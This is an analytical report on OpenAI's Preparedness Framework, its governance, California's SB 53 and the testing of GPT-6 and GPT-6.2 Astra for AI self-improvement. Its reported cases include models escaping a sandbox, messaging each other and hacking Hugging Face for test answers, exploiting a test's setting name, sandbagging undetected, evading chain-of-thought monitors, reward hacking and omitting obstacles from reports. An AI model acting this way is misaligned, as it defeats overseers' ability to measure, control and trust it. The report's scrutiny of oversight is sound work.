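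OpenAI first has to decide whether the framework covers a system. The 2025 version covers frontier models due for release, internal agents that are a substantial advance, major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The SAG decides unclear cases.

For self-improvement, this first ruling may matter more than the later ones. If the SAG found that an internal research agent was not a substantial advance, OpenAI would not have to test it under the framework or add safeguards. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings covers only "major deployments", so people outside the company might never learn about the agent or the ruling.

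Miranda Bogen also told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations. That same week, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

If the framework covers a system, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also reviews the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for better evidence that the protections work, or propose other conditions for release.

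The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision or order a different course.

Suppose the SAG finds that an internal research agent has High capability and recommends two months of security work before more staff use it. The chief executive thinks the delay would cost too much and rejects the advice. More staff then get to use the agent unless the board steps in, which it can do only if it knows about the disagreement.

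OpenAI wrote in both versions that its leadership can act without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster", or block a decision by drawing out the debate. This makes sense in an emergency, when the chief executive may need to shut a model down before the group can meet. But OpenAI did not limit the power to emergencies or to cautious decisions, so the chief executive could also release a model while the SAG was still studying it.

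OpenAI loosened some of the checks on its leadership in 2025. The earlier rules are in the governance section of the framework's first version (OpenAI, 2023).

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask for them | "Visibility into processes", and reports that it requests |
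| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testing is feasible |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits for sensitive information |

The change in reporting weakens the board's power to reverse decisions, because the board can reverse only those it hears about. The 2025 version also leaves out the Preparedness team, which the 2023 version required to run the tests and write the monthly reports, so disbanding the team would not have violated the framework's wording. OpenAI denies having disbanded it.

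### When a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI may lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. It set out this exception in the 2025 framework under the heading "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces. The exception applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then adjust its safeguards for that category on three conditions:

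- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a rival's model gives anyone instructions for making a nerve agent, a terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead. OpenAI's refusals then prevent few attacks and still get in the way of chemists with legitimate questions.

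Even for misuse, safeguards could decline step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still have the stronger safeguards. If the rival then fell to 60%, OpenAI could fall to 65%. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it judges each change against a world that has already become more dangerous.

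Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, read the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competition drives its decisions.

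OpenAI's defence rests on the conditions it attached. In its announcement of the 2025 version, it followed the sentence that drew this criticism with a promise to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions answer the charge that OpenAI would simply match its least careful competitor, but not Marcus's point about competition, because the clause still makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

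The SAG also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attached no conditions to this, so a rival's carelessness could influence a recommendation without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

The marginal-risk clause covers every Tracked Category, including AI self-improvement, but the argument about misuse does not apply there. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, whereas OpenAI could lose control of its own research agents whatever happens at other companies. Suppose a careless rival has a 10% chance of losing control of its system, and OpenAI, with full safeguards, has an independent 1% chance. The chance that at least one loses control is 10.9%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its chance rises to 5%, that combined chance rises to 14.5%. On these numbers the first condition fails, so OpenAI may not relax its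 safeguards.

OpenAI could reply that if a reckless company would otherwise be the first to automate AI research, a more careful one might reduce the overall risk by staying ahead, even with somewhat weaker safeguards. This may be true, but it relies on a forecast about the race by a company competing in it, and the rival could make the same argument with OpenAI as the reckless company.

OpenAI would also find it hard to confirm that a rival had been careless in this area, because it can test the rival's released model but can't see how the rival supervises agents internally. At High, there is little to relax because the only requirement OpenAI lists for self-improvement is security. The clause could matter much more at Critical, where a lower standard would be easier to meet and a halt could end sooner.

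### A study of what the text guarantees

Coggins and colleagues examined how far the wording of the 2025 framework constrains OpenAI's leaders. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, easy or difficult for its users. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate blocks entry. Their scale from "allow" to "demand" comes from this theory, which also includes refusals, like the locked gate, that people cannot work around. They applied the theory to the passages about OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

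To see which risks the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI requests evaluations for some of the risks in each of three categories, requests research in another three, and merely allows evaluation in the remaining 18. The repository has no separate category for self-improvement, so they placed it under dangerous capabilities and governance failure.

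The count shows that the framework is narrow, but not that it should be broader. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which OpenAI never meant to cover in a policy about risks that could kill thousands of people. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many problems outside the framework.

Their conclusion that the framework guarantees no safety practice does follow from their definition of a demand, but almost any company policy would fail that test. They point out, for instance, that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". A factory's fire-safety rules are also only a document, but they can change what people do if someone checks and managers face consequences for ignoring them. The framework's force depends on whether anyone can impose such consequences on OpenAI's chief executive.

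In the tables by Coggins and colleagues, the only thing the framework forbids is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) blocking a decision by the chief executive to bypass the group. They also doubt that the board would be an effective check, citing its failed attempt to hold Sam Altman to account in 2023, when it dismissed him as chief executive and he returned within days.

Two of their other points are weaker. They argue that by removing the Low and Medium levels in 2025, OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. But OpenAI had allowed itself to release Medium models since 2023, so removing the levels made little difference. They also write that Altman co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, citing the May 2024 announcement of its first members. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, became its chair.

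### What California's law adds

In their September 2025 paper, Coggins and colleagues left the framework's relationship with regulation to later research. That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

As Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, major AI companies must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, companies must publish a framework if they have at least $500 million in annual revenue. They generally have 15 days to report an incident in which a loss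 of control over a model causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law leaves most of the framework's contents to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a developer can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, as long as the developer doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. A promise to halt development therefore binds a company only until the company rewrites it. The law may also encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a specific one.

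### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI lacked the misalignment safeguards that this rating requires for large-scale internal use.

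OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". In the system card, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it intended to require the safeguards only when High capability in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and expert judgement, including the SAG's. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

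The framework's wording partly supports both sides. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the cybersecurity row, in the warning about autonomous models that get around monitoring. OpenAI can reasonably say that the misalignment safeguards are meant for that danger. But the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition.

The rest of the framework favours the critics. It lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that a misaligned model is safe, so OpenAI needed to demonstrate that lack in a Safeguards Report and could not use it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. If the critics read the requirement correctly, OpenAI came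 close to conceding their case.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It assumed the model was High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure this well. Some evidence in the system card suggests the model may have had such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after "tens of hours" of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. None of this proves that the model met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

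The safety difference may have been small, since the SAG considered autonomy either way. The way OpenAI settled the ambiguity is more troubling, because the interpretation it published with the model's release was less strict than the written requirement. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

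The dispute resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. OpenAI already treated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. Johnston argued that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. If he was right, the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

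### A separate framework for regulators

In February 2026, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document OpenAI was legally bound to follow. In May, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, and also used it to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company described the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

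This may mean that the rule requiring companies to follow their published frameworks does not cover the Preparedness Framework's stricter promises, including the duty to halt. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent duty. A regulator could still argue that the rule covers these promises, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. A misleading statement about either document might also break the law.

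The newer document is also less precise about self-improvement. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI copied its High and Critical thresholds almost word for word into the second and third of three risk tiers. It placed self-improvement under loss of control, where the tiers measure general skill and stealth:

- Tier 1: the model completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted.
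- Tier 2: the model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- Tier 3: the model surpasses the best experts, works alone for long periods and can evade control without reliable detection.

None of these descriptions mentions AI research or its speed. On a plain reading, a model that could fully automate AI research but was bad at hiding what it did would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but would not reach Tier 2.

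Scope is also a problem, because OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to models it has released. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It would seem not to cover an internal research agent that obeyed every instruction but sped up progress so much that nobody could keep track.

OpenAI can also change this framework. It must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. A weaker rule could apply for up to 30 days before the public knew about it.

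In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it wanted the state to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, as well as monitoring for incidents such as break-ins while models are trained and tested. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but the protections might be necessary anyway. The costs would do little to hold back companies with less than $500 million in revenue unless California also extended the law to them.

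Requiring monitoring during development would make the law better cover the stage when self-improvement happens, although OpenAI's examples concern break-ins and confidential data rather than the pace of research. To address the pace of research, OpenAI has turned to the US Congress. In a statement on national AI policy, it wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and proposed shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. A regulator could use such measures to check a rating that OpenAI now gives itself.

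## How OpenAI tests for self-improvement, and the first High rating

OpenAI starts with automated tests because they take little effort to run on every new model. If a score reaches its indicative threshold, or the SAG has other reasons for doubt, OpenAI can follow up with slower work, such as having its experts watch the model attempt a long task. Because the final rating is a judgement about all the evidence, a model can reach a test's threshold and still not be rated High.

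In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised "thresholds we can measure" for each Tracked Category. For self-improvement, it tests whether a model has the skills of a good research assistant, which is easier than measuring the model's impact.

Until November 2026, every model OpenAI released under the 2025 framework, starting with o3 and o4-mini, fell short of High for self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated its flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as High for biology and cybersecurity, but none of them reached High for self-improvement.

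### Why OpenAI replaced its older tests

OpenAI introduced its current tests for self-improvement with GPT-5.6 and used them again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI described problems with two older tests. Models were nearing the top score on Monorepo-Bench, so it was becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. Some OPQA problems turned out to be impossible for any model to solve under the test conditions.

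The flaw in OPQA could have made a model look less capable than it was. For example, if five of a test's 20 problems are impossible and the indicative threshold is 80%, a model that solves every solvable problem will score 75% and fall below the threshold.

New tests also have a drawback, because nobody can compare their scores with those from 2025. The new series was only four months old when OpenAI gave its first High rating.

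### Five tests of research skill

The most realistic of the five tests uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. The model has to search a large codebase, look at how the experiment behaved and find the cause. In the six tasks that concern alignment, OpenAI had found a model misbehaving or a faulty training environment in a past experiment, and the tested model must rediscover the problem without a hint about what to look for.

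OpenAI treats debugging skill as a possible early warning of self-improvement. Bugs can waste a lot of computing power and delay experiments. Fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure, so models may get good at debugging before they get good at the rest of research. The effect on research speed depends on how much time researchers spend on bugs. If they spend 30% of their time on them and a model does 78% of that work, total working time falls by 23% and research goes about 30% faster. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the bugs a model can't fix tend to be the ones that take longest.

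KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write kernels for OpenAI's own AI chips. Kernels are the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on such chips. Each kernel must give correct results and run faster than OpenAI's reference kernel. The model may not move the calculation to an ordinary processor or fake the benchmark result. Using OpenAI's chips probably makes the test more informative, because a model will have seen far less code for them during training than for widely sold chips.

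In NanoGPT, the model gets one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) and the code for training a small language model. It must change the code so that training reaches a set level of quality as fast as possible. OpenAI calculates the score like this:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

Negative scores count as zero. If the original code takes 60 minutes and the model's version takes 24, the score is (60 − 24) ÷ 60, or 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%. The table shows what different scores mean with a 60-minute baseline.

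| Score | Training time | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 minutes | the same |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 72.38% (best human solution) | about 16.6 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5 times |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10 times |

This scale understates progress near the top. Going from 50% to 60% cuts the time from 30 minutes to 24, while going from 80% to 90% halves it. In 2023, OpenAI gave a twofold gain in efficiency as its example of Critical research, so a ten-point rise near the top would deserve more attention than it might get on a chart. However, OpenAI cautions that success with a small model doesn't show an ability to design and carry out the largest training runs.

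PostTrainBench Lite gives the tested model an H100 GPU, internet access and five hours to improve a pretrained language model's performance on a particular benchmark. The tested model has to choose the data and the training method itself. OpenAI uses three small open models and four benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming and tool use, which makes 12 combinations.

The score for each combination runs from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for matching a reference version that is already tuned to follow instructions. If the original model gets 20% on the benchmark, the reference version 70% and the tested model's version 55%, the score is (55 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 0.7. A version that got 85% would still score 1, so the score can't show how far a version exceeds the reference. Another AI model looks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero to any attempt it catches.

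The fifth test, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle, including the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The model can make up to three submissions and see each score, which lets it improve its solution. OpenAI uses extra computing power to generate a range of strong solutions, then grades the model by ranking its ordinary attempt among them. When OpenAI tested o3-mini in 2025, it counted competition medals instead. The new ranking compares a model with other machine-made solutions, so it is less useful for judging whether the model is as good as a human engineer.

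In all five tests, the model works on a problem that someone else has chosen, so the tests are better for measuring whether it matches the assistant described in the High threshold than the research scientist described in the Critical threshold.

### Why GPT-6 Astra stayed below High

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but said it was below the indicative threshold for High. OpenAI's discussion mentions a threshold for only this one of the five tests. OpenAI also described Astra as strong at writing kernels and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at NanoGPT.

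Astra left nine bugs unsolved, so it was at most nine short of the threshold and may have been much closer. The result is also imprecise because the test has only 41 questions. If the bugs are a fair sample of those in OpenAI's research, a score of 32 is consistent with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%. A score slightly under the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that the model's ability was under it too.

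OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. It could have done the same for Astra's research ability. But High requires help equivalent to a whole engineer, and debugging is only part of an engineer's job. The decision probably made little practical difference, because the framework's table requires only tighter security at High for self-improvement, and Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity required more than that.

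The evidence from daily use was more striking than the test results. Days after publishing the system card, OpenAI announced its "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system could do work that would take a skilled researcher several days, and OpenAI's figures showed that every category of research activity had grown since the start of the year.

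The two announcements are consistent, since an intern that sometimes finishes several days' work is not yet an engineer who does so reliably. Records of OpenAI's own research are better evidence of a model's impact than a NanoGPT score, and OpenAI is free to count them. But the case on self-improvement that OpenAI published in the Astra card consisted of the five tests.

The same card describes more extensive testing for cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts watched Astra search for unknown flaws in real software over many hours, without giving it ideas, and an outside company ran its own tests. A similar study of research ability could give Astra a real open problem and a few weeks to work on it, and forbid researchers to help. It would cost far more than an automated test, but it would resemble the job the threshold describes.

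### When a score is too high or too low

A model that exploits a flaw in a test can score higher than its ability warrants. This happened in an OpenAI biology test that gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models that only one was correct, but some interim versions inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting. OpenAI learned of this from transcripts of the models' work, and it was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

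Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, is the more dangerous error here because it could lead OpenAI to rate a model too low. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it tends to do this on its own. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

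If OpenAI had assumed a conservative upper bound on Astra's ability, as the framework suggests, Astra could easily have passed the threshold on the debugging test. Astra left only nine bugs unfixed, so assuming it could have fixed those too would have given it a perfect score.

For biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained not to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version helps when refusals would otherwise hide what a model can do. It is less useful for self-improvement, because models rarely have a reason to refuse to fix a bug, and the training would not necessarily stop a model from quietly doing the work badly.

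### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

On 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and concluded that GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) noted that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, so self-improvement is the only Tracked Category in which their ratings differ.

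The split fits how OpenAI describes the models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for customers' "hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work, so it makes sense that Astra would be the better researcher.

But a model's impact depends on more than its skill per attempt. Suppose Astra fixes 85% of research bugs on the first try, while Sol fixes 70% but can make five attempts for the price of one by Astra. If those five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time, and a researcher who could quickly recognise a correct fix would be better off with Sol. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. OpenAI still has to consider how its staff would use many copies of a cheaper model before it concludes that the model's impact is below High.

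In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI divided its evidence on self-improvement into tests used to assess the High level and further assessments included for information. Its determination is a judgement based on both. The result differed from September's, when OpenAI already had agents doing several days' research work. That suggests that ability rose gradually and crossed OpenAI's threshold between the two models, without a sudden change in how OpenAI does research.

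### A rough measure of the distance to Critical

The dates of OpenAI's 2026 system cards allow a rough comparison with the fivefold pace in the lagging indicator for Critical. Eight weeks passed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and almost eleven between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of a little over nine weeks per step. If each step was as large as the one from o1 to o3, which took 20 weeks by OpenAI's reckoning, models were improving at about twice the 2024 pace.

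This estimate could be wrong in either direction. GPT-6.2's number suggests it may be less than a full generation beyond GPT-6, which would mean the pace was slower. OpenAI may also have trained the models partly at the same time, so the gap between releases doesn't show how long each one took to build. The dates also don't show how much of the speed came from AI rather than from more chips or staff.

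Even so, an average of nine weeks is much slower than the fivefold pace, and the dates don't suggest that OpenAI had met the lagging indicator by November. They also aren't evidence about the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent. To assess that, OpenAI would need tests that challenge even an excellent scientist, and some of its current tests aren't that hard. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks to any model that matches the reference, so a capable engineer and a superhuman scientist could get the same score.

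Sandbagging also matters more at this stage. If GPT-6.2 Astra hid some of its ability in tests, it could seem further from Critical than it is. OpenAI has already rated it High, so hiding ability could no longer keep it below that level.

In early September, before the rating, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that accelerating AI progress was creating new dangers, Kahn reported. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model rated High, as the framework allowed.

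### The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra

In its announcement of the ratings, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models. It had also strengthened its internal security against people who misuse a model and models that take unauthorised actions. Sol received these safeguards without a High rating for self-improvement, so that rating can't be the main reason for them. The Critical rating for cybersecurity that both models received is a more likely reason.

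OpenAI did change its analysis of the risk. Its GPT-6 Astra card set out threat models for biology and cybersecurity as the basis for its safeguards, and the GPT-6.2 card adds one for self-improvement. This helps fill a gap in the framework, whose table of thresholds lists no immediate harm from a High model in this category.

Better protection against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers) is also relevant, whatever OpenAI's main reason for it. The framework's security rules for High protect the weights, but a rival could use distillation to copy some of a model's research skill as an ordinary paying customer.

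The safeguards for internal use include monitoring and alignment checks, but OpenAI's own findings raise doubts about how well these will work on a research assistant. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The alignment results were mixed. Both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests, which had done fairly well. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But halving the rate leaves the total amount of misbehaviour unchanged if OpenAI gives its agents twice as much work, and its use of agents has been growing quickly.

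The GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In research, this could cause harm even without hostile intent. For example, an agent might fail to load half of a dataset, run the experiment on the other half and report only the result. A researcher may build on a finding that would not have held up, or conclude that a safety measure works when the agent never properly tested it. In 2024, o1 quietly loaded an easier model than the one requested, but it wasn't doing a significant share of OpenAI's research at the time.

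### How Mowshowitz read the rating

Mowshowitz reviewed the system card on 21 November and gave OpenAI "kudos" for admitting that the model had reached High rather than avoiding the issue. He had expected a model with these abilities to reach that level. He described the extra monitoring and alignment checks as "not nothing", but didn't expect them to be enough in the cases where they mattered most.

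OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting the High rating. But the admission is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave at Critical, because admitting High had few drawbacks for the company. It could still release the model, already had strong security in place, and could even expect some customers to see the rating as a recommendation. A Critical rating for self-improvement would require it to halt development.

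Mowshowitz's main worry was that OpenAI was losing ground on alignment. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and models to become harder to control. Similar scores on alignment tests would then mean that the real situation had got worse. OpenAI partly accepts his premise. In a correction to the GPT-6 Astra card, it wrote that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings, and it listed the model's awareness of being tested as a factor to consider.

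He also thought OpenAI had no plan to stop chain-of-thought monitoring from losing its value. He conceded that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the model's reasoning and its actions. This matters for now because an agent that plants a flaw in training code has to change the code, and a monitor that sees the agent's actions will see that change. But the monitor must also recognise the flaw, which becomes harder as the agent's code gets more sophisticated than anything its overseers would write.

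Mowshowitz (2026) was more pessimistic in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, written after he had gathered users' reactions for a week. He described GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but very poor at working out what a user wants. He also said it was prone to reward hacking and especially good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. He called this a "nightmare combination" as companies get closer to automating AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered the models' intelligence extraordinary but acknowledged that more work was needed to make them "nice to work with".

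If Mowshowitz is right about the model's judgement, it may not have deserved a High rating. An assistant that saves a researcher four hours but needs three hours of checking saves only one hour overall. And a model that is good at pleasing graders might have scored better on tests than its usefulness justified.

Mowshowitz's own account suggests an answer, as he found the model very useful whenever someone could set up the work so that it needed no wisdom. Much AI research is like that, since researchers can measure whether a kernel runs faster or a training run reaches its target sooner. OpenAI's researchers are also better placed than most customers to define tasks precisely. So the model might well have reached High at OpenAI while disappointing people elsewhere, and the combination he fears would be most likely to appear in AI research.

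### Who checks the tests

For GPT-6 Astra, outside organisations checked two of the three Tracked Categories. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its own biology tests, and the security company Irregular did the same for hacking. OpenAI named no outside evaluator in the section on self-improvement.

The closest thing in that card to an independent test of AI research skill is in the biology section. SecureBio gave Astra six tasks that required rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio ran the test to learn about biological risk, but rebuilding an AI model from a paper also takes research engineering skill.

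There are practical reasons for the gap. The debugging test contains OpenAI's unpublished research, and KernelGen 1P depends on OpenAI's own chips, so the company can't simply hand them to outsiders. The other three tests are easier to share because they use small models and competition problems, and two need only one H100 per attempt. An outside group could run its own versions and compare the results with OpenAI's.

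Independent scores would still leave out the most important evidence, the model's effect on OpenAI's own research. To judge that, an evaluator would have to know how often agents finish their tasks, how much human help they need, and whether they speed up research. OpenAI has this information and publishes some of it, but it chooses what to count.

Outside testers have sometimes lacked access even in areas where they are well established. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside checking of self-improvement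 was even weaker in September, because the published case for Astra's rating included no outside result that could have contradicted OpenAI's.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a scheme of embedded assessors, which could allow outsiders to check its self-improvement ratings from inside the company. To do this, the assessors would need access to the internal test results and the records of how agents affect research, and they would have to be free to publish a conclusion that differs from OpenAI's.

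## What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical in cybersecurity

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The wording is almost the same for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not yet had to apply the rule to self-improvement, so what it stopped for Astra, and for how long, is the best evidence so far of how it interprets the rule.

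The evidence is harder to interpret because a security incident in July had already led OpenAI to slow its research before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

### From the July incident to the September release

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never planned to release. Copies of the model that OpenAI meant to keep separate left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July and disclosed this the next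 day.

OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

Astra, a different model, was not involved in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. According to a White House official quoted by Axios, the company voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

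On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and wrote that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing its suspicion.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses were in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The table combines OpenAI's accounts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September with Forlini's (2026) reporting in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

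| When | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Frontier models running in research clusters, if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet | A more limited form of code execution "fairly quickly", then other work case by case |
| For two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research and work on products |
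| From 7 August | Activities involving Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra training and tests that met them |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| On 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, restarted four days earlier |

The Critical threshold did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but on 18 August it described the pause as already done, so it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI later explained that it had stopped this training, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its infrastructure after the incident. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

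The finding about Astra led OpenAI to stop a narrower range of work. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, while some training and tests already met the requirements and could continue. It moved safety and alignment work first.

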